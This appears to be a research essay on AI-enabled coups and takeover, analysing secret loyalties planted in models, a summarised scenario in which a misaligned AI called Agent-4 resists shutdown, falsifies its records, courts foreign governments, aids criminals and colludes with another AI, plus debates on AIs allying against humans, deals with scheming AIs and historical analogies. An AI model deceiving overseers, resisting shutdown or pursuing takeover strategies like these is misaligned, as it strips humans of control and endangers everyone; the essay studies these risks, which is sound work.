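Davidson is unconvinced, because a model that can hide an aim does not necessarily have one. The company may have examined the model's internals throughout training and found no sign that the model had aims of its own. Planting a loyalty might not even show that the model is good at deception in general, since the model may pass only the tests the plotters taught it to pass and the weaker tests of outside auditors. If the company has a more sophisticated test that the model has never practised on, the chief could still trust the result.

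The chief does better to test the model for hidden aims before he plants the loyalty, as Davidson seems to imagine. If he runs his best test afterwards, it should expose his own plot along with any other hidden aim. If he trains the model to pass that test, he can no longer learn anything from it. Even if he tests first, he has to hope that planting the loyalty does no damage.

Davidson thinks planting a secret loyalty would add little risk. It teaches the model to deceive, which is a dangerous skill, but he sees no reason it would make the model disloyal to the person it learns to serve. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario worries that it gives the model a motive to scheme and requires it to get values past its monitors undetected. An AI that can do this with the chief's values can probably do it with others. *Secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* adds that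 planting a broad loyalty may make a model responsive to other distant parties who can credibly offer it what it seeks, and that removing the loyalty may not undo this.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In his 2026 post, Banerjee mentions a study in which models trained to write insecure code became malicious in many unrelated ways. But he also cites two studies of planted loyalties, one by Lamerton and Roger, in which the models behaved as intended without such side effects. Those loyalties were far simpler than lasting devotion to a person's changing interests, so the results offer the chief only limited reassurance.

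Davidson's first reply, that the company may have good tests, also looks weaker than it did in 2025. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish models in ordinary use from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. A company might have better private methods, but a careful chief would want to see them catch such a misaligned model before relying on them.

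Filan then asks how confident the chief would need to be that the AI has no hidden aim of its own. Even a chief who is 95% sure would be accepting a 5% chance of hastening an AI catastrophe. Filan considers that a large risk to take for more power, since the heads of AI companies already seem to have comfortable lives. Davidson replies that companies may deploy models with a 5% chance of misalignment anyway, and that making such a model loyal to the chief may not raise that chance much.

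Filan answers that a coup also requires putting the AI in more places and giving it more power than the company had planned. Davidson calls this a good point that he hadn't thought of. The plotters would want to get their AI into the army before another company's AI controlled half of it, and a company worried about misalignment would hesitate to do that. Davidson still expects companies to deploy their AI widely because they won't worry much about misalignment. Filan concedes that if a company is already deploying its AI nearly everywhere, going 20% further for a coup probably makes little difference.

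*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* is more pessimistic than Filan about the plotters. It suggests that many of them might accept a 90% risk of AI takeover for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

### The chief's choice in numbers

Filan and the forum post describe people who value what they already have very differently. Let ruin, in which the AI displaces the chief, have the value 0, and let sole power have the value 1. Holding back leaves him with his present position, which has a value *s* somewhere between the two. If *s* is 0.95, he would give up his position only for a gamble with a better than 95% chance of sole power, so *s* already includes his dislike of risk. Let *p* be his confidence that the AI is loyal. Then:

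value of acting = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

value of holding back = *s*

The chief acts when *p* is greater than *s*. Filan's contented chief, with *s* = 0.95 and 95% confidence, is at the threshold, and any more doubt would stop him. A chief with *s* = 0.05 acts once his confidence passes 5%. The plotter in the forum post, who goes ahead with 10% confidence, must value his present position at less than 0.1.

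If both kinds of chief judge the odds correctly, the contented one acts only when the chance of betrayal is below 5%, while the reckless one may act when it is as high as 95%. Hybrid takeovers would then come mostly from reckless chiefs and from contented ones who overestimated their AI's loyalty. The calculation leaves out the harm an AI takeover would do to everyone else, who didn't choose the gamble.

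The chief may also get caught first. If exposure is as bad for him as ruin and happens with probability *d*, acting is worth only (1 − *d*) × *p*. With a 10% chance of exposure, acting is worth at most 0.9, so the contented chief holds back however loyal he thinks the AI is. The risk deters the reckless chief much less. A 50% chance of exposure raises the confidence he needs only from 5% to 10%, and a 90% chance raises it to 50%.

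Davidson's point about careless companies lowers the value of holding back, because a misaligned AI might take over even if the chief does nothing. Let *r* be the probability that it does. Holding back is then worth *s* × (1 − *r*(1 − *p*)), and the chief acts when *p* exceeds *s*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *sr*).

| Chance that a misaligned AI takes over even if the chief holds back | Confidence the contented chief needs (*s* = 0.95) | Confidence the reckless chief needs (*s* = 0.05) |
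|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 90% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 66% | 0.5% |

In the last row, even the contented chief would act despite believing there was a one in three chance of betrayal, because he expects a misaligned AI to ruin him even if he held back. Fear of misalignment deters him only if holding back would keep him safe, so it deters him less as companies give their AI more power in the ordinary course of business.

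The value of holding back also depends on what the chief expects to happen next. The fictional founder of OpenBrain has wealth, status and a company at the front of its field, which suggests a high *s*, but he acts because he expects the government to push him aside. If he thinks there is an even chance that this will cost him everything he values, his *s* falls from 0.95 to 0.475, and he needs only about half as much confidence as before. His AI adviser could lower his *s* by exaggerating what the government is about to do, without making any claim about its own loyalty.

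## An AI that offers its help to rival governments

In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a misaligned AI gains power through more than a dozen governments, which run it even though they know that the United States shut it down as probably dangerous. The president with his robot army and the chief of OpenBrain, by contrast, both believe that their AI serves them.

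Steven Veld's scenario is a variation on *AI 2027* with two main changes. OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it. And Agent-4, OpenBrain's misaligned model, resists when people decide to shut it down. In one ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does not resist, which Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group that published it, now calls a flaw.

### The offer

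As in *AI 2027*, Agent-4 tries to pass its own aims on to its successors. In September 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find evidence of this, and in October somebody leaks their memo to the press. The president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the Elaris model, to test each other. Elara-3 is aligned and correctly concludes that Agent-4 isn't. But Agent-4 has doctored its own records and points out everything odd in Elara-3's behaviour, so the human scientists reading the results can't be sure. The White House decides that an AI "more likely than not to be misaligned" must be removed.

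By then there are copies of Agent-4 abroad. China has stolen one, and China's leading model, which is also misaligned and is later named Deep-2, has secretly agreed to work with Agent-4. Agent-4 thinks it could get what it wants either by taking over the world or by bargaining for a share of the world's resources. Governments would be useful for either, because they have data centres, weapons and leaders it can influence. The United States and China have strong models of their own and can do without Agent-4, but most other countries can't. So it makes itself available to anyone who wants to run it and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries.

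Agent-4 begins its message by claiming that the United States shut it down because it refused to be a tool of American dominance. It admits that the leaders are right not to trust it completely, but argues that they should trust the United States even less. It warns that within a year the Americans will have a superintelligence and will be able to turn every other country into a client state. With its help, it says, these countries could keep up for a while and press the United States to stop. They could watch everything it did and shut it down if it stopped acting in the national interest. If they declined, they would fall behind the countries that accepted. To leaders who might be tempted, it adds that its abilities are useful for personal and political gain.

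This last offer is the closest the story comes to an AI-enabled coup, since a leader who accepted it could use Agent-4 against his own legislature or courts. Veld doesn't follow any leader who does so. In the rest of the story, governments are mostly trying to protect their countries.

The United States threatens to expel the diplomats of any government that runs Agent-4 and to restrict trade with it. It also offers countries that accept inspections 15% of its AI computing power and access to Elara-3, and gives its closest allies limited votes on the committee that oversees its AI. Many countries agree. Others, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse because American computing power would leave them dependent on American goodwill, while a copy of Agent-4 in their own data centres seems to be under their control. They start by giving Agent-4 low-stakes work.

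### From low-stakes work to missile targeting

Agent-4 needs these governments to become desperate, so it secretly helps hackers, terrorists and organised criminals. Crime then falls sharply for governments that let it into their police work and cyberdefence. Agent-4 and Deep-2 also spread anti-American messages through chatbots and tens of thousands of fake accounts. Some countries threaten to bomb American data centres, and most people expect a war.

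Under this pressure, many governments put Agent-4 in charge of the targeting systems for their drone swarms and cruise missiles. Others are more careful, but this gives them little protection because Agent-4 can hack their military software and leave hidden weaknesses in it. Deep-2 gains a similar hold on much of China's military technology. Neither AI manages to break into any country's nuclear command.

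At this point in the story, the two fictional AIs put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and most of that depends on turning humans against one another. They don't expect to do better by waiting, because the United States has far more computing power and Elara-3 will soon overtake them.

They therefore push for a crisis. On 4 December, Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. Elara-3 advises restraint, and the United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. With no world war to exploit, Agent-4 and Deep-2 contact Elara-3 directly and propose a settlement.

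Deep-2 and Agent-4 care little about Earth and are willing to leave it to Elara-3 in return for most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 holds the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets more than Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government, which is far stronger than any of Agent-4's hosts. The three AIs then design a fourth, Consensus-1, to run on most of the world's AI chips. Its official job is to enforce an AI arms-control treaty, but it also secretly enforces the division of space.

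Elara-3 reports all of this to the White House. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their governments only about the treaty. Agent-4 had recruited its hosts by promising to protect them from American dominance. But in the following decades, the Chinese Communist Party and other authoritarian regimes fall, realising too late that the AIs have betrayed them, and countries join a world government led by the United States.

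### How a weak side gets three quarters

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model of war that helps explain a seemingly odd result, that two AIs with a 10% chance of taking over would come away with 75% of space. In the model, each side compares its share under a deal with what it would expect to get from fighting. Fighting destroys resources, so there is usually some deal that both sides prefer to war.

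Let *w* be the probability that the AIs would win a war, and let *a* and *h* be the damage that war would do to the AIs and to the humans, as fractions of everything at stake. The AIs will accept any share above *w* − *a*. The humans expect (1 − *w*) − *h* from fighting, so they will give up any share below *w* + *h*. The possible deals lie between those two figures.

If *w* is 0.1, the AIs can get 75% only if *h* is at least 0.65, which means the humans must think war would cost them about two thirds of everything there is to win. The calculation is rough, because the chance of a takeover isn't quite the chance of winning a war, but it is consistent with Veld's explanation. Elara-3 hates the death and destruction that a war would bring and, like the people it represents, would prefer a small certain share to a gamble. Agent-4 and Deep-2 will risk annihilation for a chance at everything.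 An AI that minds destruction less than people do can therefore get much more from them than its strength alone would justify.

Kokotajlo finds the story a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the war games his group runs. He suggests that the United States might have kept racing and won, or that a third world war might have broken out. Veld thinks the deal could plausibly have collapsed, and says he had it hold in the story partly because that was easier to model.

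### Hosts who know the risk

In a typical hybrid takeover, the AI has to convince the plotters that it shares their aims. Agent-4 only needs its hosts to believe that they can stop it in time, and it tells them that some distrust is warranted. It still lies to them about why the Americans shut it down, its work with criminals and the settlement.

A government can weigh this gamble the same way a company chief can. Suppose it values a successful partnership with Agent-4 at 1, life under American dominance at 0.2, and betrayal by Agent-4 at 0. It should then accept if it is more than 20% confident that Agent-4 will keep its side of the deal.

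The promise about the plug lowers that figure. Let *s* be the value of refusing, and let *c* be the value of what the government has left if Agent-4 betrays it and the government pulls the plug. The government accepts when its confidence exceeds (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). With *s* at 0.2 and *c* at 0.1, about 11% is enough. If pulling the plug would put the country back exactly where it started, *c* equals *s*, the threshold is zero, and the government loses nothing by accepting.

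But the government can switch off only the copies in its own data centres. It can't reach the copies in other countries or the weaknesses that Agent-4 has planted in its military software. It also can't retrain Agent-4 to be more obedient, because the AI has become very good at protecting its aims. And by the time the government has a reason to shut Agent-4 down, it is in the middle of an international crisis and relies on the AI to fight crime and aim its missiles.

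Each government that accepts Agent-4's help also makes refusing less attractive to the others, since they would have to live beside neighbours who have that help. A government can reason carefully at every step and still end up with a dangerous AI aiming its missiles, because its choice depends on what it expects others to do. Private plotters could face the same pressure. An ambitious general who doubts his AI may still accept its help if he thinks a rival general is about to make a deal with it.

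The American offer of computing power was the most direct response to this, because it gave governments more to gain by refusing. It won over many of them, and might have won over more if it had also guaranteed access to future models.

### Offering people power

The Agent-4 scenario is an example of divide and rule. The online commenter on Forethought's coup report who listed the risky steps plotters would take also called this "a classic strategy for misaligned AI takeover". The AI offers greedy people chances to increase their power, and it gains influence each time one of them accepts. The commenter believes the conquistadors worked this way. If a country has procedures that stop people from gaining power illegitimately, fewer people accept the AI's offers.

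This argument works well for generals and company chiefs, but less well for most of Agent-4's hosts, who are frightened of a foreign power rather than greedy and may be acting legally when they choose to run a foreign AI. Laws against coups would not have stopped them. Something like the American offer might have, or an agreement among the lagging countries to refuse its help together.

Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, described the international version in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He expected countries that lagged behind in AI to be willing to trade a great deal for the latest capabilities. A misaligned AI that had escaped its developers' control could approach North Korea, Russia or China and offer technology in exchange for infrastructure, such as server farms under its control. The government would have trouble trusting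 the AI, but the AI could provide some things whose benefits were immediate and easy to check. It could also point out that another government might accept if this one refused.

Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army, and hoped that even Russia and China would refuse. Shulman replied that the AI could say it wasn't hostile to humanity and that treating its partners well afterwards would require little of it, which he thought "not totally unbelievable". He added that it could combine the offer with threats, including threats against individual leaders whose movements it had learned by hacking, and that it might negotiate better than any human politician, with far more information about the other side.

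The AI may not need many allies. Shulman pointed to the American-led invasions of Iraq, in which better sensors and more accurate weapons produced casualty ratios he put at around 100 to 1. An AI that gave a few friendly countries that kind of advantage could quickly make them too dangerous to attack, and their industry could then grow under its direction. In the conquests he had in mind, the invaders relied on local allies for most of the fighting and gradually subjugated them too.

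Shulman's escaped AI could also threaten the world with biological weapons, which would give it something like the standing of a nuclear power. Without such a threat, an AI would depend more on persuasion, but he warned that people resist persuasion and that none of these tools was a "magic weapon" by itself. He thought people would probably have lost much earlier, when the AI gained control of the software meant to monitor and restrain it. The AI would make offers to foreign governments after that, or instead of quietly waiting for people to build it an army.

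### Human allies or AI allies

Agent-4 makes deals with both people and AIs, but it keeps only its deals with AIs. It is not obvious that a misaligned AI would generally prefer other AIs as partners. The question came up in July 2025 in the discussion under Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. That post is about an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who argued that a superintelligence would find it harder to defeat humanity than *AI 2027* assumed.

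Finnveden suggested that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. A commenter, GideonF, was unsure, because with three such AIs, one might do better by helping humans defeat the other two in exchange for, say, 80% of all the resources humanity could ever reach, instead of a third.

Davidson also asked why the AIs would side with each other rather than with some human group, since an AI that allied with humans could report all the others, and humans can make their offers openly. Finnveden replied that the AIs would probably find some way to communicate with one another too. Davidson accepted that, but thought it would at best make them as good at talking to each other as to humans.

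They disagreed more about promises. Davidson argued that humans can make credible offers through legal institutions they are committed to upholding. A misaligned AI plans to take power by lying and breaking the law, so other AIs have reason to doubt its word, much as revolutionaries often turn on each other once they have destroyed the rule of law. Finnveden expected the AIs to try to ensure that each kept some bargaining power after the takeover, rather than rely on promises.

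Veld's scenario illustrates Finnveden's point. Agent-4 and Deep-1 first combine into a single system of hundreds of thousands of copies, so that neither can seize power without the other. Later, the three AIs bind themselves by building Consensus-1 together. The human leaders also trust Consensus-1, but they can't check what it will do.

Thane Ruthenis, another participant, thought this problem made it impossible for humans to strike a real deal with a superintelligence. Humans couldn't verify that it would keep its word, and if they asked it for tools to check, it would supply tools that didn't work. GideonF's AI would accept the humans' help against its rivals and then betray the humans. Ruthenis's objection is strongest against an AI far more capable than people. Davidson's hopes look more reasonable for the weaker AIs that might exist when a coup first becomes possible.

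Finnveden thought humans were less than 50% likely to make a good offer, even if large, credible offers could prevent an AI takeover. Davidson conceded that the AIs would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals while humans might not, but he noted that a few people could make an offer without everyone agreeing to it. They might also not have to offer much, if the AI gets most of what it wants from modest resources and values each further addition less.

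Finnveden agreed about what it would take to win the AI's help. He suggested that "a big bitcoin wallet" might be enough for an AI that was easy to satisfy. If the AI wanted much more, he thought a few individuals without a government behind them would struggle to offer a lasting guarantee, because they couldn't give it legal rights that others were unlikely to revoke, or weapons to defend its share.

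Finnveden doubted that once AIs were much more capable than people, people could tell which AI was right when one reported another. Davidson thought there might still be strong evidence that ordinary people could understand, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself out of its developer's computers. The Agent-4 scenario partly supports both views. Elara-3 truthfully reports Agent-4, and human experts can't confirm the report, but together with earlier evidence it persuades the president to act.

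*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* goes further than Finnveden and argues that the AIs could cooperate without communicating. Each would know that all of them would gain by conspiring. If they reason similarly enough, each could also expect that if it conspires and shares the gains honestly, the others will too. Because they would exchange no messages, it would be much harder to catch them arranging a deal. But the AIs would have to be confident that they think alike, and an AI that is wrong about this risks exposing itself to one that would report it.

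Davidson's point about legal institutions applies mostly to lawful governments. A company chief who is planning a coup is also breaking the law and lying, and no court would enforce his promise to an AI. A misaligned AI choosing between allies would have as much reason to doubt his word as another AI's. He can still offer it things another AI may lack, such as access to a leading company's computers and protection from its auditors.

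### Explicit bargains with a schemer

Some safety researchers want developers to make deals with scheming AIs. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes this as a third line of defence, for when developers have failed to align a model and can't reliably monitor it. The developers would offer the model money or computing power to do its job in good faith or to turn itself in. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, a misaligned AI accepts such a deal because it lacks good alternatives. It shows the developers how it is dangerous, stops sabotaging their work and gives them strategic advice. Most of the payment stays in escrow until the world is stable enough for people to judge whether the AI cooperated.

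Someone plotting a coup could also make a deal with a scheming AI. Suppose the head of an AI company discovers that his best model has aims of its own. He tells nobody, and offers the model most of the resources in space if it first helps him seize power and then serves him for 20 years. They could then cooperate without the model having to fake loyalty or him having to solve alignment.

The AI might accept even if it doubts that the chief will keep the promise. If it values a reward 1% less for each year it has to wait, a reward in 20 years is still worth about 82% of its value today. Suppose the AI's only alternative is to try to take over alone, with a 10% chance of success, and it values the promised share nearly as much as having everything. It should then accept if it is more than about 12% confident that the chief will keep the promise.

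Keeping the bargain is harder because of what Goldstein calls a power shift. A side that is rapidly becoming stronger can't credibly promise to keep accepting its current terms. Here the bargain itself causes the shift, because the chief gives the AI an army and lets it train its successors. After a few years the AI might be able to take everything at once with little risk, and it would have no selfish reason to wait for year 20. It might leave him alone if that meant giving up almost nothing, as Agent-4 leaves Earth alone, but he would be relying on its indifference.

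The chief has reasons to cheat as well. He could spend the 20 years looking for a way to build a truly loyal model and then switch the old one off in year 19. The AI would expect this, and its best protection would be to make sure early on that he couldn't switch it off. That would displace him near the start of the agreed term, even if the AI then served him faithfully until the end.

*Making deals with early schemers* sets conditions for a workable deal that rule out most of this. One is that the AI should not have a high probability of taking over, or of making a successor that shares its interests and can take over. The chief needs a model that can do both, since it has to seize a country for him and keep serving him through its successors. Escrow wouldn't help him either, because the payment has to survive a coup that gives him control of the courts and banks.

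The chief at least knows that his AI's aims differ from his own and can prepare for that, unlike a plotter whose AI deceives him. While the coup is still a plan, each of them can expose the other. The AI could send the evidence to the police, and the chief could tell his safety team that the model is scheming, so both have reason to keep their word. After the coup, there is no independent police force or safety team to tell.

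## Historical cases of allies and guards who took power for themselves

People seeking power have often relied on helpers they couldn't fully control, and some of those helpers later took power for themselves. In Mexico, the Tlaxcalans joined Hernán Cortés against the Aztec empire. In Bengal, a general took the throne with the help of the East India Company. In Egypt, a sultan bought slaves to guard him, and they overthrew his dynasty.

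### The Tlaxcalans and Cortés

Tlaxcala was a confederacy of four provinces that had held out against the Aztecs for decades. By 1519 enemies surrounded it, and its neighbour Cholula had recently gone over to the Aztec side. When Cortés arrived with a few hundred Spaniards, the Tlaxcalans fought him.

The Tlaxcalans were winning their war against the Spaniards, according to the historian Ross Hassig in *Xicotencatl*. The Spaniards had lost more than 45 men and were down to about 250, many of them wounded or ill. But Tlaxcalan losses were also heavy, and the confederacy's rulers had seen that Spanish guns, crossbows and horsemen could break up a battle line, which Mexican armies could rarely do to one another. With a few Spaniards beside their own large army, they might defeat the Aztecs. Victory over the Spaniards would also have strengthened the army's commander, Xicotencatl the Younger,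 so his rival Maxixcatl, who ruled another province, had reason to end the war.

Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans then tested their new ally. In October 1519 Cortés went to Cholula, which wasn't on his route to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. He killed its nobles and installed a new ruler. The Spaniards said they had discovered an ambush, but Hassig finds no good evidence of one and suspects that the Tlaxcalans prompted the visit. Cortés passed the test, but because a conqueror had as much reason to attack Cholula as a faithful ally did, the Tlaxcalans learned only that he would fight their enemies, not what he would want once those enemies were gone.

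The Tlaxcalans and Cortés also understood their agreement differently. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo explains that a dominant city in central Mexico usually taxed its subjects and left them to run their own affairs. Spain was building an empire of direct control. The Tlaxcalans thought they had gained an ally, but Cortés presented them to the emperor as new subjects, writing that Xicotencatl had come to him with about fifty leading men and asked to enter the royal service (letter extract in Fitch, 2004, *Cortes Meets Xicotencatl, Tlaxcala Chief*).

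In the first year of the alliance, the Spaniards were the more dependent partner. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove them out of Tenochtitlan, and by Hassig's count more than 865 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcalans died. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, whose rulers could have destroyed them. Xicotencatl argued for ending the alliance, but the rulers renewed it on terms more favorable to Tlaxcala, including lordship over three nearby cities.

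That winter the balance of power shifted toward Cortés. Smallpox killed Maxixcatl, and a boy of twelve or thirteen succeeded him. Cortés won over a faction in Texcoco, which gave him troops, supplies and a base close to Tenochtitlan. The Tlaxcalans cut the timber for the thirteen ships he needed for the siege, then sent their army to join him. In the spring of 1521 he hanged Xicotencatl, supposedly for desertion. Hassig doubts the charge, since other allies came and went without punishment, and points out that Cortés could now safely remove the man most likely to turn Tlaxcala against him. Tlaxcala's rulers accepted the hanging. They had lost their hold over Cortés months before Tenochtitlan fell, largely because they had given him what he needed to win the war they both wanted.

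Still, the Tlaxcalans did better than most. Carballo writes that they had some autonomy as an "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century and fought in further Spanish conquests from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States. According to Mexico News Daily's *Tlaxcala's role in the Conquest led to ongoing cultural repercussions*, the Spaniards also promised them privileges that other indigenous peoples lacked, such as keeping their own names. Ocon, in *La República de Los Indios*, credits their leaders' skill in appealing to various colonial authorities. Documents in the Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* show that they were still defending their status in the eighteenth century. Other allies fared worse. In its 1560 *Letter to the King of Spain*, the Council of Huejotzingo asked for relief from the city's massive new tribute.

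The plotters in a hybrid takeover could not count on similar treatment. The Spaniards were few, spoke none of the local languages at first, and needed native nobles to govern and native soldiers to fight. The Tlaxcalans could also appeal to the king, who ranked above Cortés. An AI that had taken over a country could speak to everyone in their own language and run the administration itself, and the plotters would have nobody to appeal to.

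### Mir Jafar and the East India Company

Mir Jafar, a senior commander in the army of Bengal, wanted to replace the province's ruler, the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah. The nawab had fallen out with leading nobles, the province's richest bankers and the British East India Company, a trading firm with its own troops. The Company wanted compensation for his capture of Calcutta in 1756, better terms of trade and a friendlier ruler. In June 1757 it signed a secret treaty with Mir Jafar. At the battle of Plassey later that month, Robert Clive led about 3,000 Company troops against the nawab's army of some 50,000. Most of that army stood by because its commanders had joined the plot, and Mir Jafar became nawab.

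This case comes closer to a hybrid takeover than the Mexican one, because a few insiders seized their own state with the help of an outside force that answered to someone else. A merchant named Omichund threatened to expose the plot unless he got a share of the money, so Clive had two versions of the treaty drawn up and showed him the false one, which included his share. Once the battle was won, Omichund could no longer do any harm, and Clive told him he would get nothing. A chief executive who had struck a bargain with a scheming AI would be in Omichund's position once the coup succeeded.

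Mir Jafar became dependent on the Company almost at once. He had promised it and the inhabitants of Calcutta more than 17 million rupees, but the treasury held far less than the plotters had expected. To pay the debt, he had to hand over the revenue of several districts, which left him less money for his own soldiers. He then needed the Company's troops to fight rebels and invaders, and the treaty made him pay the troops' costs too.

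In 1760 the East India Company replaced Mir Jafar, the nawab of Bengal, with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave it three districts. Mir Qasim seems to have understood the danger of depending on the Company. He moved his capital further from Calcutta and hired European officers to train his own army. War broke out in 1763, and the Company restored Mir Jafar. The next year it defeated Mir Qasim and his allies, who included the Mughal emperor. In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the right to collect the revenues of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The nawabs kept their title and an allowance.

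The Company had displaced Mir Jafar by 1760 at the latest, five years before the emperor granted the Company the revenues of the whole province. Mir Qasim tried too late to regain control, and he lost the throne as a result.

Mir Jafar could largely see that the Company wanted trade and money, and it demanded payment from him. There is little reason to think that Clive planned in 1757 to govern Bengal, and the directors in London were wary of acquiring territory. A helper with no hidden aim can therefore displace a ruler who owes it more than he can pay and has no other army. A ruler whose AI hid its aims would have even less warning than Mir Jafar, and there would be no directors or Parliament to call the AI to account, as Parliament later did with Clive.

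### Conquest as a precedent for AI takeover

Writers on AI mostly use the conquistadors to answer the objection that an AI starting out in one laboratory would need godlike technology to overpower the rest of the world. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk based on his earlier posts, Kokotajlo offers three counterexamples: Cortés, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who won Portugal control of ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. Their advantages were real but modest. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, and many of Cortés's men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour because it was more comfortable and almost as good.

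In Kokotajlo's account, military takeover is mostly diplomacy. People obey a claimant when they expect others to obey him too, and each victory brings new allies for the next battle. A conqueror can therefore start small and never has to be stronger than all his opponents combined. In the discussion after the talk, one participant said that native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army.

Carl Shulman similarly said in his interview with Patel that the Spanish example made it more plausible that human factions, each pursuing its own interests, would do much of the work of subjugating humanity for an AI.

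Daniel Filan, in the audience for Kokotajlo's talk, questioned how modest the Spanish advantage was. He suggested that if Aztec weapons couldn't pierce Spanish armour, the Spaniards could keep inflicting losses without suffering any, which is a sort of godlike power. Kokotajlo replied that the armour mattered a lot, but that many conquistadors died in battle and Cortés's force was nearly destroyed several times.

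Critics also point to disease, and the dates in Mexico partly support them. The Aztecs drove Cortés out in the summer of 1520. By autumn smallpox was raging in Tenochtitlan, where it killed the new king, Cuitlahuac, and Cortés's successful siege came the following year. But the epidemic also struck Cortés's allies, and he had allied with Tlaxcala before it began. Albuquerque had no such help from disease, though he mostly took port cities rather than whole empires. A cautious conclusion is that a small force can win when something has already thrown its opponents into disorder. A coup would do that to a country, so this limit on the precedent gives little reassurance about hybrid takeovers.

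Luck is hard to rule out as an explanation for these takeovers. When asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen expeditions had found little and then starved, and said this had nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro. If Tlaxcala's rulers had voted to fight on for another week, few people would have heard of Cortés. The Bengal and Egypt cases are also famous partly because the helper won. Famous cases can show how a helper takes over, but to know how often it happens we would also have to count the allies and guards who stayed loyal.

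Unlike these conquerors, a scheming AI would spend years pretending to share its allies' aims. Patel compares this to Lyndon Johnson's career, drawing on Robert Caro's biographies. Over several decades, Johnson persuaded southern conservatives that he was on their side and that making him president was the only hope for their cause. As president, he pushed through the Civil Rights Act. His patrons were shrewd people who knew him well and could judge him by his record. It is still hard to tell how much Johnson had hidden his views and how much he had changed them. But the southerners kept their seats in Congress after losing on civil rights, while plotters betrayed by their AI would have no office from which to resist.

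### The Mamluks of Egypt

A ruler's own guards, like foreign allies, can displace him. In 1239 most of the soldiers of al-Salih Ayyub, a prince of the Ayyubid dynasty, deserted him, and a rival took him prisoner. A small group of his mamluks, soldiers he had bought as slaves, stayed with him. When he became sultan of Egypt the next year, he bought many more, mostly Turkish boys from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and housed his best regiment on an island in the Nile. These soldiers had no families or factions in Egypt and owed their positions to him.

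Al-Salih's mamluks seem to have been loyal to him for the rest of his life. In 1249 King Louis IX of France invaded Egypt, and al-Salih died during the campaign. His mamluks helped to defeat the French, who surrendered in April 1250. By then al-Salih's son Turanshah had arrived to take the throne and begun promoting his own men over his father's. In early May the mamluks killed Turanshah. Al-Salih's widow ruled for a few months, and then a mamluk commander named Aybak became sultan. For a while he kept an Ayyubid child as co-ruler. Mamluks governed Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

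Al-Salih had better evidence of loyalty than most rulers get, because his mamluks had stood by him even when it was against their interests. But this showed loyalty to him, not to his family. His son Turanshah made the mistake of letting these powerful guards see that he meant to replace them. Someone who trains an AI to serve him personally should ask what it will do after he dies, or if he changes so much that it no longer counts him as the same principal.

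Slave soldiers sometimes removed a ruler without ending his dynasty. The Ottoman janissaries, for example, overthrew several sultans, but each time another member of the same family took the throne.

### The guardianship dilemma

Political scientists use the term "guardianship dilemma" for the problem that a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, use a simple model to find that the dilemma does not get worse as outside threats grow. The usual view is that it does, because the ruler then needs a stronger army.

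In the model, a ruler gives a general an army, and the general decides whether to stage a coup. Afterwards, whoever commands the army must use it to face an outside threat. Let *S* be the strength of the army, which depends on its resources and the general's competence, and let the ruler's own guards have strength 1. A coup succeeds with probability *S* / (*S* + 1). The army defeats an outside threat of strength *T* with probability *S* / (*S* + *T*). Ruling is worth 1 to the general, loyal service is worth *b*, and attempting a coup costs him *c*. If the coup fails or the outside enemy wins, he gets nothing. His options are then worth:

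staying loyal = *b* × *S* / (*S* + *T*)

staging a coup = *S* / (*S* + 1) × *S* / (*S* + *T*) − *c*

Suppose that *b* is 0.25, *c* is 0.3 and the army's strength is 4, so that a coup would succeed four times in five. If the outside threat has a strength of only 1, a coup is worth 0.34 to the general and loyalty 0.20, so he rebels. When the threat's strength rises to 4, a coup is worth 0.10 and loyalty 0.125, so he stays loyal. He would still face the enemy after a coup, and power is worth less to him the more likely he is to lose it to an invader. McMahon and Slantchev give the example of Mali, where officers overthrew the president in 2012 and then faced the same Tuareg rebellion.

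In general, the army stays loyal when

*T* ≥ (*S* / *c*) × (*S* / (*S* + 1) − *b* − *c*)

A ruler who knows *T* can keep the army just weak enough to satisfy this condition. He can also choose a general from a group that already does well under his rule, which raises *b*, or take precautions that make a coup more costly, which raises *c*. In the model, coups then never happen, but the army may be too weak for the enemy it has to fight.

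In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler does best to hire the most competent general available and limit his resources. They checked this against Saddam Hussein's high command at the end of the Iran-Iraq War. Of its 27 members apart from Saddam, 19 kept their posts or were promoted over the next few years, although they were now experienced commanders with no war to fight. Four others can't be traced, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

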